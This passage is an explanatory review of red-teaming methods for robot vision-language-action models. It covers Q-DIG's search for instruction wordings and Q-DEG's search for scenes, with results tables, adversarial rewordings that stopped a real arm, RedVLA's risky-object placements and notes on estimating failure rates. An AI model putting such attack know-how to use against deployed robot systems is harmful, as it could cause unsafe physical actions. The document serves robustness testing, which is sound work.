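A vision-language-action model starts as a vision-language model, a neural network that has learned from internet images and text to answer questions about pictures. Engineers then train it on demonstrations, which are recordings of robots doing tasks correctly, until it produces arm movements instead of text. They hope it keeps its general knowledge and can handle objects and phrases that don't appear in the demonstrations.

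*Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (Xu, 2026) describes the two main designs of general-purpose robot models. An autoregressive model, such as OpenVLA or π0-FAST, represents movements as a sequence of symbols and predicts the symbols one at a time, as a language model predicts words. A flow-matching model, such as π0.5, has a second network that starts from random numbers and adjusts them in several steps until they form a short stretch of movement. Because the starting numbers are random, a flow-matching model may succeed on one run and fail on the next in exactly the same scene.

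The instructions in the demonstrations vary little in wording. *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues) found this in an audit of several common training datasets. LIBERO, the most widely used benchmark, has only one instruction per task, and its scenes vary little too. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks are the training tasks with the objects moved almost imperceptibly. A score above 95% on LIBERO is therefore weak evidence that a model can cope with a different kitchen or a different user.

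### Q-DIG: searching for instructions

Red-teaming means deliberately looking for inputs that make a system fail or misbehave. Karnik, Hong and colleagues applied it to robot instructions in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (2024). They showed a vision-language model a picture of the scene, asked it for challenging instructions, and used the ones that caused failures as examples in the next round. On one benchmark, a robot model's success rate fell from about 90% with the original instructions to 53% with the generated ones.

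This method, ERT, doesn't control which kinds of wording it tries, and some of its instructions sound unnatural. Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation*, give the example "spot the red and white can lying flat and push it with precision". Their own method, Q-DIG, has an archive with eight cells, one for each style of wording. They adapted the idea from Rainbow Teaming, a quality-diversity search for prompts that make chatbots give harmful answers. Q-DIG repeats four steps:

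1. Pick a stored instruction, starting with the original one.
2. Give it to a vision-language model together with a picture of the scene and a target style, and ask for ten new instructions. Do this five times and keep the set whose instructions differ most from each other.
3. Have the robot model carry out each new instruction several times in simulation.
4. Ask a language model which style the instruction actually has, then update that style's cell as in MAP-Elites.

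If p is the share of attempts that succeed, the score is

p × (1 − p)

which is highest when the robot succeeds half the time and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. Srikanth and colleagues chose this score because an instruction that always fails may be so strange that it no longer describes the task. The table shows the archive for one task, "put the bowl on top of the cabinet". The scores run from 0 to 1, so they are four times p(1 − p), and the last column follows from them.

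| Style of wording | Score of the elite | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 1.00 | 50% |
| Uncommon vocabulary | 0.96 | 40% or 60% |
| Addressing the robot like a person | 0.96 | 40% or 60% |
| Vague adverbs such as "carefully" | 0.64 | 20% or 80% |
| Unnecessary detail about how to act | 0.96 | 40% or 60% |
| Wordy reformulation | 1.00 | 50% |
| Slang or casual speech | 0.96 | 40% or 60% |
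| References to senses the robot may lack | 0.84 | 30% or 70% |

Every style produced an instruction on which the model was unreliable. But failure rates of 20% and 80% get the same score, so the archive alone doesn't show which styles are the most harmful. Even a perfectly natural instruction scores zero if it always fails, so Q-DIG would replace it with any instruction that fails only some of the time.

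On average, Q-DIG filled 97% of the eight cells for the LIBERO tasks, compared with 36% for a language model that rephrased the original instruction and 33% for ERT. This comparison favours Q-DIG because it was the only method that aimed for the eight styles. A study with 40 people gives better evidence that the instructions are realistic. Participants ranked three instructions for each task by how human they sounded, and Q-DIG's average rank was 1.67, ahead of rephrasing (2.10) and ERT (2.24). When they rated each instruction separately on a seven-point scale, Q-DIG scored about one point higher than ERT but not significantly higher than rephrasing.

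### The wordings that stopped a real arm

Srikanth and colleagues ran Q-DIG on a simulated copy of a real tabletop, then gave four of the instructions to a real arm. The arm ran OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with an improved training recipe, and had to push a Coke can. The project's website, *Red Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation*, gives the exact wording of the instructions; the table shortens three of them.

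| Instruction | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| The original | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| "meticulously exert force upon the aluminum beverage container" | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Locate the coke can, reach for it, touch it and push it gently | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| A long, polite request to move the "coca cola beverage container" | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Five short steps, from moving towards the coke can to retracting the arm | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

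The two instructions that caused the most trouble both call the can a "container", while the other two say "coke can". Length doesn't explain the failures, because the five-step instruction worked every time. The model may depend on the object's familiar name, but we can't be sure because the four instructions differ in many ways. A tester could check this by changing only the noun.

### Training on the discovered instructions

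To make the models more robust, Srikanth and colleagues trained them further on relabelled demonstrations. They divided each LIBERO task's 50 demonstrations among nine instructions, the original and eight from Q-DIG. No new demonstrations were needed, because the correct movement is the same however the user phrases the request. They did the same with instructions from ERT and from rephrasing, and held out two instructions per method and task for testing.

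The table gives the average success rate over the original instruction and the six unseen ones. GR00T N1.6 is a model from NVIDIA.

| Model | Before | Trained on rephrasings | Trained on ERT | Trained on Q-DIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 76.9% | 55.8% | 87.3% | 82.1% |
| π0.5 | 76.8% | 82.6% | 82.4% | 82.3% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 33.9% | 42.5% | 36.8% | 49.4% |

Instructions with more varied styles, such as Q-DIG's, aren't reliably better training data. Training on Q-DIG's instructions helped all three models, but it was clearly the best choice only for GR00T. On Q-DIG instructions the models hadn't seen, success rose from 63.9% to 88.9% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 67.5% to 73.4% for π0.5 and from 33.7% to 55.1% for GR00T. However, GR00T's success on the original instructions fell from 77.0% to 64.8%. In a second simulator, OpenVLA-OFT's success rose from 37.0% to 52.2% after training on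 Q-DIG's instructions and to 60.5% after training on rephrased ones, the largest gain.

After training on other Q-DIG instructions, the real arm also followed the instruction about the aluminum container more often, in 7 of 10 attempts instead of none.

Q-DIG ran for only 3 to 12 rounds because each instruction needs several simulated attempts. Srikanth and colleagues suggest addressing this with a surrogate model, as in the package-stamping study.

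### Q-DEG: searching for scenes

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) present Q-DEG in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*. Q-DEG changes the scene but not the instruction. They used LIBERO-Spatial, a set of ten tasks in which the robot picks up an object from a described place. Srikanth and colleagues had avoided this set for Q-DIG because each starting scene belongs to only one task and the models solved the tasks from the images alone. That matters less when only the scene changes, but success on these tasks doesn't show that a model understands the words "next to the plate".

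A scene has 25 parameters:

- the two table coordinates of each object (ten numbers, which makes five objects)
- the position and orientation of the camera (six)
- the position of the lamp (three)
- the colour of the table background (three)
- the colour of reflections (three)

Moving objects freely could make the instruction false. If the instruction mentions "the bowl next to the plate" but the bowl ends up far from the plate, it would be unfair to count a failure. Q-DEG therefore repairs each scene before simulating it, much as the kitchen study did, but it minimises the sum of the squared changes. Suppose "next to" means at most 15 centimetres apart, and the search has put the bowl and the plate 35 centimetres apart. Moving only the bowl by 20 centimetres gives a sum of 20² = 400, while moving each object 10 centimetres towards the other gives 10² + 10² = 200, so the program moves both.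 As in the package study, larger repairs lower the search's score.

### Hard but solvable scenes

A repaired scene can still be impossible, for instance if the camera can't see the bowl. The football study dealt with lost causes by checking whether another policy did better. Q-DEG needs no second policy. It lets the model try each scene four times and scores it as follows:

| Failed attempts out of four | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
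|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |

One success proves that the scene is solvable and supplies a demonstration for later training. Zhao and colleagues call scenes with one to three failures "feasibly adversarial".

The rule determines how difficult the preferred scenes are. If the model fails with probability q in each attempt, all four attempts fail with probability q⁴. The average score is then

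q − q⁴

which is highest at q ≈ 0.63. A scene with a failure rate of 90% has an average score of only 0.24, because all four attempts fail about two times in three. Q-DEG is therefore likely to pass over the scenes in which a model almost always fails, and these may worry a tester most.

Zhao and colleagues also sampled the parameters uniformly from their whole permitted range. In 3,200 attempts across 800 scenes, this produced no hard but solvable scenes for π0-FAST, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and 179 for π0.5, because the models failed consistently in most scenes. Some of the scenes where they failed consistently may be impossible, and others may only be too hard for these models. Having a person steer the simulated arm in a sample of those scenes would help distinguish the two.

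The rule can also let in easy scenes. A model that succeeds 95% of the time still has a 19% chance of failing at least once in four attempts. This seems to have happened with the random search described below. A scene qualified only if the model succeeded in at most three of four attempts (75%), but when Zhao and colleagues retested π0.5 on some of the qualifying scenes, it succeeded 77.4% of the time.

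### The model's activations as measures

Q-DEG takes its measures from inside the model, whereas in the earlier cases people chose measures such as the distance between bottles or the number of turns in a road. At the start of each attempt, Q-DEG records the activations in the last layer before the model produces its movement. These activations are numbers that the network computes from the image and the instruction, and Zhao and colleagues describe them as the model's "first impression" of the scene. The search looks for failures that begin with different activations.

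With Q-DEG, nobody has to guess in advance which differences will matter. In the joystick study, for example, no one had thought to measure the alignment of the bottles, but if a network reacts differently to aligned bottles, its activations will differ too. However, Q-DEG needs access to the inside of the model, which quality-diversity testing normally doesn't. Its map is also harder to read, because its axes don't represent simple properties like distance or brightness.

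The activations consist of 1,024 to 4,096 numbers, depending on the model, which is far too many for a grid. Zhao and colleagues reduced them to two with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. They computed these directions from the activations in 32 random scenes per task and divided the plane into a 100 by 100 grid.

The two directions keep only about half of the variance. Two scenes that differ only in the discarded half fall in the same cell, so the search is not rewarded for finding both. At four attempts per scene, 3,200 attempts can fill at most 800 of the 10,000 cells.

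Distances between activations may also miss differences that matter physically. Xu measured the distances between objects in the activations of seven models and compared them with the objects' differences in 12 properties. In the part of the network that produces movements, the distances matched differences in price best and did not reflect fragility at all. A search that relied on these distances might treat a glass cup and a steel cup as the same case. However, Xu varied the objects, while Q-DEG mainly varies their positions, the camera and the light.

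### What 3,200 attempts found

Q-DEG searches with CMA-MAE, which raises its thresholds gradually. This breaks ties, which are common because a scene can have only four different scores. Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with a random search that drew scenes close to the original task, and with CMA-ES, which looked only for high failure scores. All three searched for failures of π0-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, using the same parameters, repair and budget.

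Every method found hundreds of hard but solvable scenes. For the first two models, CMA-ES found about as many as Q-DEG, but its scenes clustered around a few configurations. For π0.5, the most robust of the three models, Q-DEG found more than CMA-ES. Q-DEG's scenes were also the most varied for every model, as measured by using an image-recognition network to compare pictures of them. The search did not use this network, so the result doesn't simply reflect what Q-DEG optimised.

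The researchers then trained each model on its own successes. They kept the shortest successful attempt from every hard but solvable scene, and added a tenth of the original training data to keep the model from getting worse at the default tasks. They set aside 20% of each method's scenes for testing. The table shows success rates before and after this training.

| Model and test scenes | Before | Trained on random scenes | Trained on CMA-ES scenes | Trained on Q-DEG scenes |
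|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST: default | 96.8% | 68.6% | 82.6% | 89.6% |
| π0-FAST: random | 29.2% | 39.4% | 37.8% | 48.7% |
| π0-FAST: CMA-ES | 27.9% | 38.5% | 24.8% | 29.8% |
| π0-FAST: Q-DEG | 54.8% | 51.3% | 36.9% | 56.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT: default | 96.2% | 94.8% | 86.7% | 93.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT: random | 56.3% | 82.3% | 68.8% | 78.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT: CMA-ES | 45.8% | 52.5% | 48.3% | 75.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT: Q-DEG | 47.2% | 50.8% | 55.6% | 69.1% |
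| π0.5: default | 98.4% | 85.6% | 93.6% | 95.6% |
| π0.5: random | 77.4% | 78.0% | 83.3% | 88.1% |
| π0.5: CMA-ES | 55.0% | 49.4% | 69.2% | 58.0% |
| π0.5: Q-DEG | 38.0% | 61.8% | 70.5% | 81.8% |

π0.5 improved the most. It succeeded 98.4% of the time on the default tasks but only 38.0% of the time on the scenes from Q-DEG. Training raised its success rate on the Q-DEG scenes to 81.8% and lowered its rate on the default tasks to 95.6%.

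Some of this gain is expected, because the models were trained and tested on scenes from the same search. Scenes from the other searches are a stricter test, and the results on them were more mixed. On the CMA-ES scenes, training with Q-DEG raised π0.5 only from 55.0% to 58.0%, while training with CMA-ES raised it to 69.2%. π0-FAST gained little on the Q-DEG and CMA-ES scenes, and on the CMA-ES scenes the model trained on random scenes did better. Training on random scenes also gave OpenVLA-OFT its best results on random scenes and on the default tasks. Averaged over the four test sets, though, training with Q-DEG gave the best results for all three models.

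A search that finds more scenes also produces more training data, so variety may not be the only reason for Q-DEG's lead. But the results for OpenVLA-OFT suggest that variety matters. CMA-ES and Q-DEG found about the same number of scenes for this model, but the average after training was 64.8% with CMA-ES and 79.2% with Q-DEG.

### Grippers that gathered in the wrong place

Zhao and colleagues repeated the procedure for a real arm with two tasks, grabbing a bowl in the centre of the table and grabbing one next to a plate. They first trained π0.5 on 40 simulated demonstrations per task, then limited each search to 832 simulated attempts and trained the model on the successful ones. The base model got the same amount of extra training on the original demonstrations. Each version had 20 real attempts per task, and an attempt counted as a success if the gripper closed around the rim of the right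 bowl within three minutes.

The researchers marked where the gripper ended up each time. The failures of the base model and the models trained with random search or CMA-ES often formed clusters. In the second task, the base model frequently moved to an empty spot to the upper right of the bowl, while the model trained with CMA-ES often ended up to the bowl's lower right. The model trained with Q-DEG reached the bowl more consistently.

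The clusters of end points on empty table suggest that the models had learned to move to certain places, which was usually enough to reach the bowl in simulation. If a model had looked for the bowl and slightly misjudged its position, the end points should have scattered around the bowl. A mismatch between the real and simulated cameras could also shift the arm to one side, but all the models used the same arm and cameras, so a mismatch alone doesn't explain why their end points gathered in different places. A tester could move the bowl by 10 centimetres and measure whether the end points move with it.

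Zhou and colleagues ran tests of this kind in simulation. When they moved the target object, the arm went to where the object had been during training. The models OpenVLA and π0 always failed once the object was moved more than 0.2 simulator units, and π0.5 always failed at about twice that distance. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm still closed its gripper at the usual spot. It made nearly the same movement even when the instruction was a random string of letters. When *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a robustness benchmark, changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene, the models almost always carried out the original task.

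Models ignore nonsense instructions but fail when Q-DIG rewords a sensible one, probably because of the choice of tasks. When each scene has only one task, a model can learn to recognise the scene and ignore the words. Q-DIG used a set of tasks that all start from the same scene, so the model must use the instruction to determine which task to do.

### Other red-teaming of robot models

Most other recent methods also search for failures but differ in what they reward. In *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming*, Tong, He and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an instruction generator, rewarding both variety and failures. Its instructions cut the average success rate from 93.3% to 5.9%. This figure can't be compared with Q-DIG's because Q-DIG aims for instructions that work about half the time.

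*FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) measured how much variety alone helps to find failures. The tests varied which of seven objects the robot had to pick up, and the object's position and orientation. With random scenes, GR00T N1.6 failed 35.6% of the time. Choosing each scene to be as different as possible from the earlier ones barely changed this (36.5%). Adding a simple classifier that learned from past attempts which scenes were likely to cause failures raised the rate to 65.3%, and the failures covered slightly more of the table. Variety alone is therefore a poor way to find failures, and a search also needs something to steer it towards them, such as the failure score in Q-DEG.

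A robot can also do damage and still complete its task. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a single risky object to a scene that the robot can handle and moves it closer to the arm's path until the arm hits or grabs it. For π0.5, this led to the unsafe behaviour in 95.5% of attempts. Across the six models tested, most of these incidents happened while the robot was working on its task, and sometimes it went on to finish. Q-DIG and Q-DEG would count those finished attempts as successes, because they record only task completion.

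Neither method changes the weight of objects. Xu increased the weight of a simulated mug from 16.5 to 186.1 grams and showed it full of coffee. π0.5 had handled the empty mug without trouble but dropped the full one. Most of the models Xu tested lifted heavy and light objects in much the same way. A scene search could find such failures if it varied weight, but the tester would also have to make the extra weight visible or mention it in the instruction to give the model a chance to adapt.

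## What the cases share and where they differ

The table below compares the seven cases. Its last column shows whether anyone tested the behaviour on hardware or repaired it.

| Case | What the search varied | Objective | Measures | Size of one search | Most unexpected behaviour | Cause | Hardware test or repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick arm | bottle positions, user's path | completion time | distance between bottles, input variation, rationality (two at a time) | 10,000 scenarios | stops at the front bottle while a steady user steers to the one behind | cost function favours any bottle near the hand; user's push weakens | failed on a real arm too; designers changed the cost function |
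| Shared kitchen | layout | team performance or regret | workload split or team fluency | 10,000 kitchens | doesn't back out of a corridor to let the person pass | robot treats a random step as deliberate | no hardware; 27 people played 12 kitchens online |
| Package table | package positions | completion time | package distance and wrong-goal probability, or path length and waiting time | 10,000 simulations | reaches for the person's package although its best guess of their goal is right | policy adds up the probabilities behind each motion | failed on a real arm too |
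| Football | positions of players and ball | regret | ball position, reference policy | 5,000 iterations | shoots into its own goal unforced | unknown | neither |
| Lane keeping | shape of the road | closeness to the lane's edge | two of five road and driving properties | 10 hours | fails in map cells where it had handled the training roads | unknown | neither |
| Traffic | one driver's acceleration and steering | collision or near miss | steering change, impact time, impact angle | same number of scenarios for all methods | lets a car that drifts slightly off its path hit its side | probably a braking rule that ignores vehicles at the side | neither |
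| Robot models | wording (Q-DIG) or scene (Q-DEG) | frequent but not constant failure | style of wording, or the model's activations | 3 to 12 rounds, or 3,200 attempts | pushes a "coke can" but not a "container" | unknown, perhaps reliance on the familiar noun | real arm: 0 of 10, then 7 of 10 after training |

The program's rules explain the behaviour, or at least suggest an explanation, in the four cases with hand-written policies, but nobody has established a cause in the three with neural networks. Developers can sometimes repair a fault without knowing its cause. Further training improved the robot model's response to "container", although nobody knows exactly why it had failed. But without a known cause, a tester has to try other wordings one by one to learn which ones the training also fixed. With the joystick arm, a tester can use the faulty cost function to identify risky arrangements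 of bottles, including ones the search never generated.

### Three conditions for finding an unforeseen failure

Together, the cases suggest that a search can find and keep a failure nobody predicted if three conditions hold:

- The generator can produce the situation. The traffic search couldn't find a car that enters a closed lane, because its scenarios contained no cones or signs.
- The objective rewards the failure. If it counts only whether a robot finishes its task, a robot that knocks over a glass and then finishes gets the same score as a careful one.
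- The measures keep the failure from being crowded out. A cell holds one scenario, so a rare failure disappears from the archive if a more common one with an equal or higher score already occupies its cell.

None of these requires the tester to know the failure in advance. In the joystick study, no measure described whether the bottles stood in a line, but the search could still find the column because it could move the bottles and a timeout scored highly.

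The choice of measures still mattered. If the archive had used only the distance between bottles, a timeout with an erratic user and a timeout with a steady user would have competed for the same cell. Both would have scored 10 seconds, so whichever was found first would have kept the cell. Because erratic users are much easier to find, the column would probably have been lost. Input variation prevented this by giving steady users their own cells. Measures therefore have to separate a failure from more common ones, but they don't have to identify its cause.

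Two unforeseen failures can still share a cell, so testers should save every failure they simulate and look through the discarded ones as well.

An objective can also reward the right kind of failure and still narrow the search. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) reports that the driving-test tool AV-Fuzzer kept returning to the same near-collision pattern because its objective depended on distance. A method that targeted different kinds of conflict between vehicles found a similar number of collisions but a much wider range.

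### Does searching for diversity pay?

*Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) was an early direct comparison of quality-diversity search with other ways of testing trained policies. It used three standard tasks: landing a spacecraft, walking on two legs over obstacles, and driving a taxi through a grid to pick up and deliver a passenger. The searches kept each policy fixed and varied only the starting situation.

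One study compared MAP-Elites, novelty search, random testing and MDPFuzz, which favours situations that lead to unfamiliar sequences of events. Each method had ten runs of 5,000 tests on each task. MAP-Elites looked for low total reward and used two measures per task. For the spacecraft, these were its horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touched the ground.

The table shows how many failures each method found relative to random testing.

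| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft | up to 206% more | up to 152% more | about the same |
| Walker | 30% more | 56% more | 17% more |
| Taxi | up to 12% more | 23% fewer | 27% fewer |

MAP-Elites was the only method that beat random testing on all three tasks. The evidence that it found more varied failures is weaker. It found failures in 189% more archive cells than random testing on the spacecraft task, but the number of cells with failures did not differ significantly between the methods on the other two.

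Even on the spacecraft task, the result depended on how the researchers measured variety. When they compared the final states of the failed landings instead of the first contact with the ground, the failures from the quality-diversity methods were up to 30% less spread out than those from random testing. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the spacecraft touched down in many different places but then often hit the same edge of the landscape.

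The choice of measures also affected how many failures the searches found. With each of four pairs of measures for the walker, MAP-Elites found between 11.5% and 30% more failures than random testing. Novelty search ranged from about 20% fewer failures than random testing to 90% more. It has no objective to guide the search when the measures are unhelpful.

MDPFuzz turned out to be a weak example of diversity-guided testing. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) found serious bugs in the original code and wrote a new version. They compared it with a copy that was not guided towards unfamiliar events. On all seven tasks, the simpler copy found at least as many failures, with 33% more in a driving simulator and 175% more in an aircraft collision-avoidance task. On every task except driving, MDPFuzz spent more time calculating which events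 were unfamiliar than running tests.

This affects the results for DiCriTest, the tool from the traffic section that searches box by box, because Chu and colleagues compared it with MDPFuzz. DiCriTest's advantage might be smaller against the simpler copy.

#### When random search covers failures as well

Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, examined how much of the region of failing inputs a search covers. They tested an automated parking system and a network that recognises handwritten digits. For each, they ran a dense, even grid of tests to learn roughly where the failures were. They then measured the average distance from a known failure to the nearest test a search had found.

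None of the study's three search methods covered the failures better than random testing. All three used Pareto optimisation, which pursues several objectives at once and keeps the best trade-offs between them. In the parking test, the objectives were how close the car came to a pedestrian and how fast it was going at that moment. A test counted as a failure if the car was both too close and too fast. The failures therefore fill a two-dimensional area on a graph of distance and speed, but the best trade-offs form only a curve along its edge. As a Pareto search improves, it moves towards that curve and away from the milder failures.

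Adding fresh random tests and a reward for novelty to one of the methods closed about half of its gap to random testing. The study didn't include an archive divided by measures, so it isn't direct evidence against MAP-Elites, but it shows that a reward for variety may not be enough to spread a search over all the failures.

Two studies had better results with guided search, but they had different goals. *Dynasto* (2026) counted failures instead of measuring how well they covered the failing region. A genetic algorithm found more failures than random search on both driving systems tested, with large effect sizes. *TESTNAV* (2026) looked for the combinations of input distortions that harm a system most for a given amount of distortion. A Pareto search suited this task because the goal was to find the best trade-offs. In one experiment, *TESTNAV* scored 0.704 for how quickly it found them, compared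 with 0.510 for random search and 0.557 for a greedy search that always moved to the best neighbour.

Q-DEG's scenes were much better training data than those from CMA-ES for the robot model OpenVLA-OFT, but only slightly better for another, π0.5. Zhao and colleagues also trained π0.5 on scenes drawn uniformly from the whole range of parameters, which raised its average success rate from 67.2% to 75.7%. Training on CMA-ES scenes raised it to 79.1%, and training on Q-DEG scenes raised it to 80.9%. The random scenes therefore gave more than half of Q-DEG's gain, although only about 180 of them were hard but solvable.

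These comparisons support running random search alongside any quality-diversity search. Random search is easy to set up, and it may do nearly as well when failures are common. MAP-Elites had its largest advantage on the spacecraft policy, which rarely failed in random tests.

### Comparing two planning algorithms

The same kind of search can show where one algorithm does better than another. *QD-MAPPER* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to multi-agent path finding, which means planning collision-free routes for many agents on a grid. Automated warehouses use path-finding algorithms to coordinate their robots. Researchers usually test these algorithms on a standard set of 33 maps.

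QD-MAPPER generated 10,000 maps per experiment with CMA-MAE. A small neural network drew each map, and a repair program connected all the open areas. The measures were the number of obstacles and how much the map's local patterns of walls and floor differed from those of standard mazes. QD-MAPPER ran the algorithm being tested on each map with five sets of starting points and destinations.

The first experiments tested six algorithms separately. One of them, LaCAM3, had solved 99% of the standard benchmark but ran out of time on generated maps that had long corridors with only one entrance tile. PBS, which gives some agents priority over others, sometimes reported that it had found no solution, a failure that had not appeared on the standard maps.

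The researchers then compared algorithms in pairs. For PBS and EECBS, which guarantees a total travel time within a set factor of the optimum, the objective was the absolute difference in computing time:

|time of EECBS − time of PBS|

In an earlier comparison, EECBS did better than PBS on five of six maps. In QD-MAPPER's archive, the two performed similarly on most maps, and each was clearly better on some. Qian and colleagues checked selected maps with 200 sets of starting points and destinations, because a large difference between the two over only five sets can arise by chance. EECBS succeeded in 95.5% of cases and PBS in 69.5% on one map, while on another the rates were 56.5% for EECBS and 96.5% for PBS.

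Scoring maps by the absolute difference in runtime can hide cases where one of the algorithms is faster. Suppose two maps belong in the same cell, and EECBS is 8 seconds faster on one while PBS is 9 seconds faster on the other. The archive keeps only the second map, so PBS appears to be the better choice for maps of that kind. A tester could avoid this by building two archives, one for each algorithm's largest advantage. Someone choosing an algorithm for a particular warehouse would also need to know which of these maps resemble it.

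### Why an archive doesn't give a failure rate

A map with many failing cells can belong to a system that hardly ever fails. Each cell shows the worst scenario found there, however untypical it is, and some cells describe situations that are far more common than others. The failure rate in use is

p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + p₃q₃ + …

where p is the share of uses that fall in a cell, and q is the share of those uses that end in failure. An archive tells a tester that q is above zero in some cells. It contains neither p nor the size of q.

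Suppose an archive has 100 cells and the search has found failures in 40 of them, but those 40 cells make up only 0.1% of real use. Even if the system failed every time in those cells, they would add only 0.1 percentage points to the overall failure rate. The following table assumes that the system fails one time in ten in those cells and once in 1,000 uses in the other 60, where the search missed some failures.

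| | 40 cells with known failures | 60 other cells |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the map | 40% | 60% |
| Share of use | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Failures per use | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Contribution to the failure rate | 0.01% | about 0.10% |

The overall failure rate is about 0.11%, although 40% of the map shows failures. Fixing all 40 failing cells would make the map look much better but prevent only about one failure in eleven, because the rest would happen in cells that look safe.

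Several statistical methods estimate the rate itself:

- Random sampling draws situations as often as they occur in use and counts the failures. If n independent tests produce none, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure.
- Stratified sampling draws random situations from each cell separately, measures the failure rate there and multiplies it by the cell's share of use. The elites can't replace these samples, because the search chose them for being bad.
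- Importance sampling tests dangerous situations more often than they occur and gives each result less weight to compensate.
- Subset simulation splits a rare failure into more common steps. If one drive in ten comes within 5 metres of another car, one in ten of those comes within 2 metres, and one in ten of those ends in a collision, the collision rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%.

An archive can make importance sampling more efficient by identifying cells where failures occur. In the example, 10,000 random tests would include about ten from the 40 failing cells, and one of those ten would fail. If a tester instead takes half of the tests from those cells, about 500 fail. These cells are 500 times as common in the tests as in real use, so each failure counts as 1/500. The cells' estimated contribution to the overall failure rate is therefore 500 × 1/500 = 1 failure per 10,000 uses, or 0.01%.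 This is the correct value, and it is based on 500 observed failures instead of one. The other half of the tests must still cover the remaining cells, or the estimate will leave out failures that the search missed.

All these methods need a realistic model of use. In their replication study of MDPFuzz, Mazouni and colleagues ran about four million evenly spaced starting forces for the spacecraft and found a failure rate of roughly 0.5%. This is the rate when all those forces are equally likely, and the real rate could be quite different if gentle starts are more common. For the joystick arm, a tester would have to find out how often people put one bottle behind another and then reach for the back one.

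### Archives with many measures

Using more measures can distinguish more kinds of failure, but each one multiplies the number of cells in the grid. With ten intervals per measure, a grid has 100 cells for two measures, 10,000 for four and 10¹⁶ for sixteen, which is more than any simulator could fill.

Another option is to fix the number of cells and spread them evenly over the measure space, but the cells then get wider as measures are added. If 10,000 equal cells were cubes, each would span 1% of every measure's range with two measures, 10% with four, 32% with eight and 56% with sixteen. With very wide cells, a small change to a scenario would nearly always leave it in the same cell, so the search would lose the intermediate scenarios that lead it to new kinds of failure.

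One approach is to let a computer find a few measures that summarise many differences. Q-DEG does this by compressing a robot model's activations into two numbers. Zhao and colleagues found that each additional number would add much less information than the first two.

Learned measures can also pick up differences that don't come from the scene. π0.5 starts each calculation from random numbers, so its activations can differ between two runs in the same scene. The researchers therefore ran an additional calculation that always started from zero and used its activations as the measures. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) also proposes an unsupervised method, for problems where the useful measures aren't known in advance.

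Another option is to replace the grid with an archive that stores a scenario if it differs enough from those already there. Samvelyan notes that the football search could use this kind of archive, which grows as the search finds new behaviour.

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, replace the cells with a smooth score called Soft QD. They compare each solution to a lamp. Its brightness is its objective value f, and its light fades with distance in the measure space. The brightness at a point b is

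v(b) = the largest value of fₙ × exp(−‖b − bₙ‖² / 2σ²)

where bₙ contains the measures of solution n, and σ sets how far the light reaches. The Soft QD score adds up the brightness over the whole measure space. As σ approaches zero, it becomes equivalent to the ordinary QD-score on a very fine grid, apart from a constant factor.

This total is too hard to maximise directly, so their algorithm, SQUAD, maximises a simpler lower bound. Leaving out a constant factor, the bound is the sum of all the objective values minus a penalty for each pair of solutions:

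penalty = √(fᵢ × fⱼ) × exp(−d² / γ²)

Here d is the distance between the two solutions' measures, and γ sets how far apart they need to be to count as separate. If two kitchen scenarios both time out at 60 seconds and have identical measures, the penalty is 60 and the pair scores 120 − 60 = 60, the same as one scenario alone. At a distance of γ, the penalty falls to 22 and the pair scores 98. At 2γ, the penalty is about 1, so the two count almost fully as separate failures.

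The bound is inaccurate when solutions crowd together. For example, three identical timeouts score 180 − 3 × 60 = 0, although one alone scores 60. The error shrinks as solutions spread out, and the penalty favors such spreading. A tester still has to choose γ, much as they would choose a cell size. In an image-generation task, a larger γ gave more variety but lower average quality.

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis tested SQUAD on an artificial problem with 4, 8 and 16 measures. Versions of CMA-ME and CMA-MAE that use gradients did slightly better than SQUAD with 4 measures. SQUAD had the highest average QD-score with 16, but its lead over the CMA-MAE version was not statistically significant. In a harder image task with seven measures, SQUAD's QD-score was 2,550, compared with 390 for the next-best method.

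These experiments didn't involve robots or vehicles. SQUAD uses gradients, which measure how the objective and every measure change when a parameter changes slightly, and a robot simulator usually can't calculate them. A surrogate model could supply approximate gradients, as in the package study, but they helped in only one of that study's three archives.

A set of failures that differ along sixteen measures would also be hard for a person to understand. Testers can instead run several searches with two measures each, as Zohdinasab and colleagues did with five pairs for the lane-keeping network. Sixteen measures would give 120 possible pairs, so testers would still have to choose which to try.

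## What the cases suggest for testing the goals of more general AI systems

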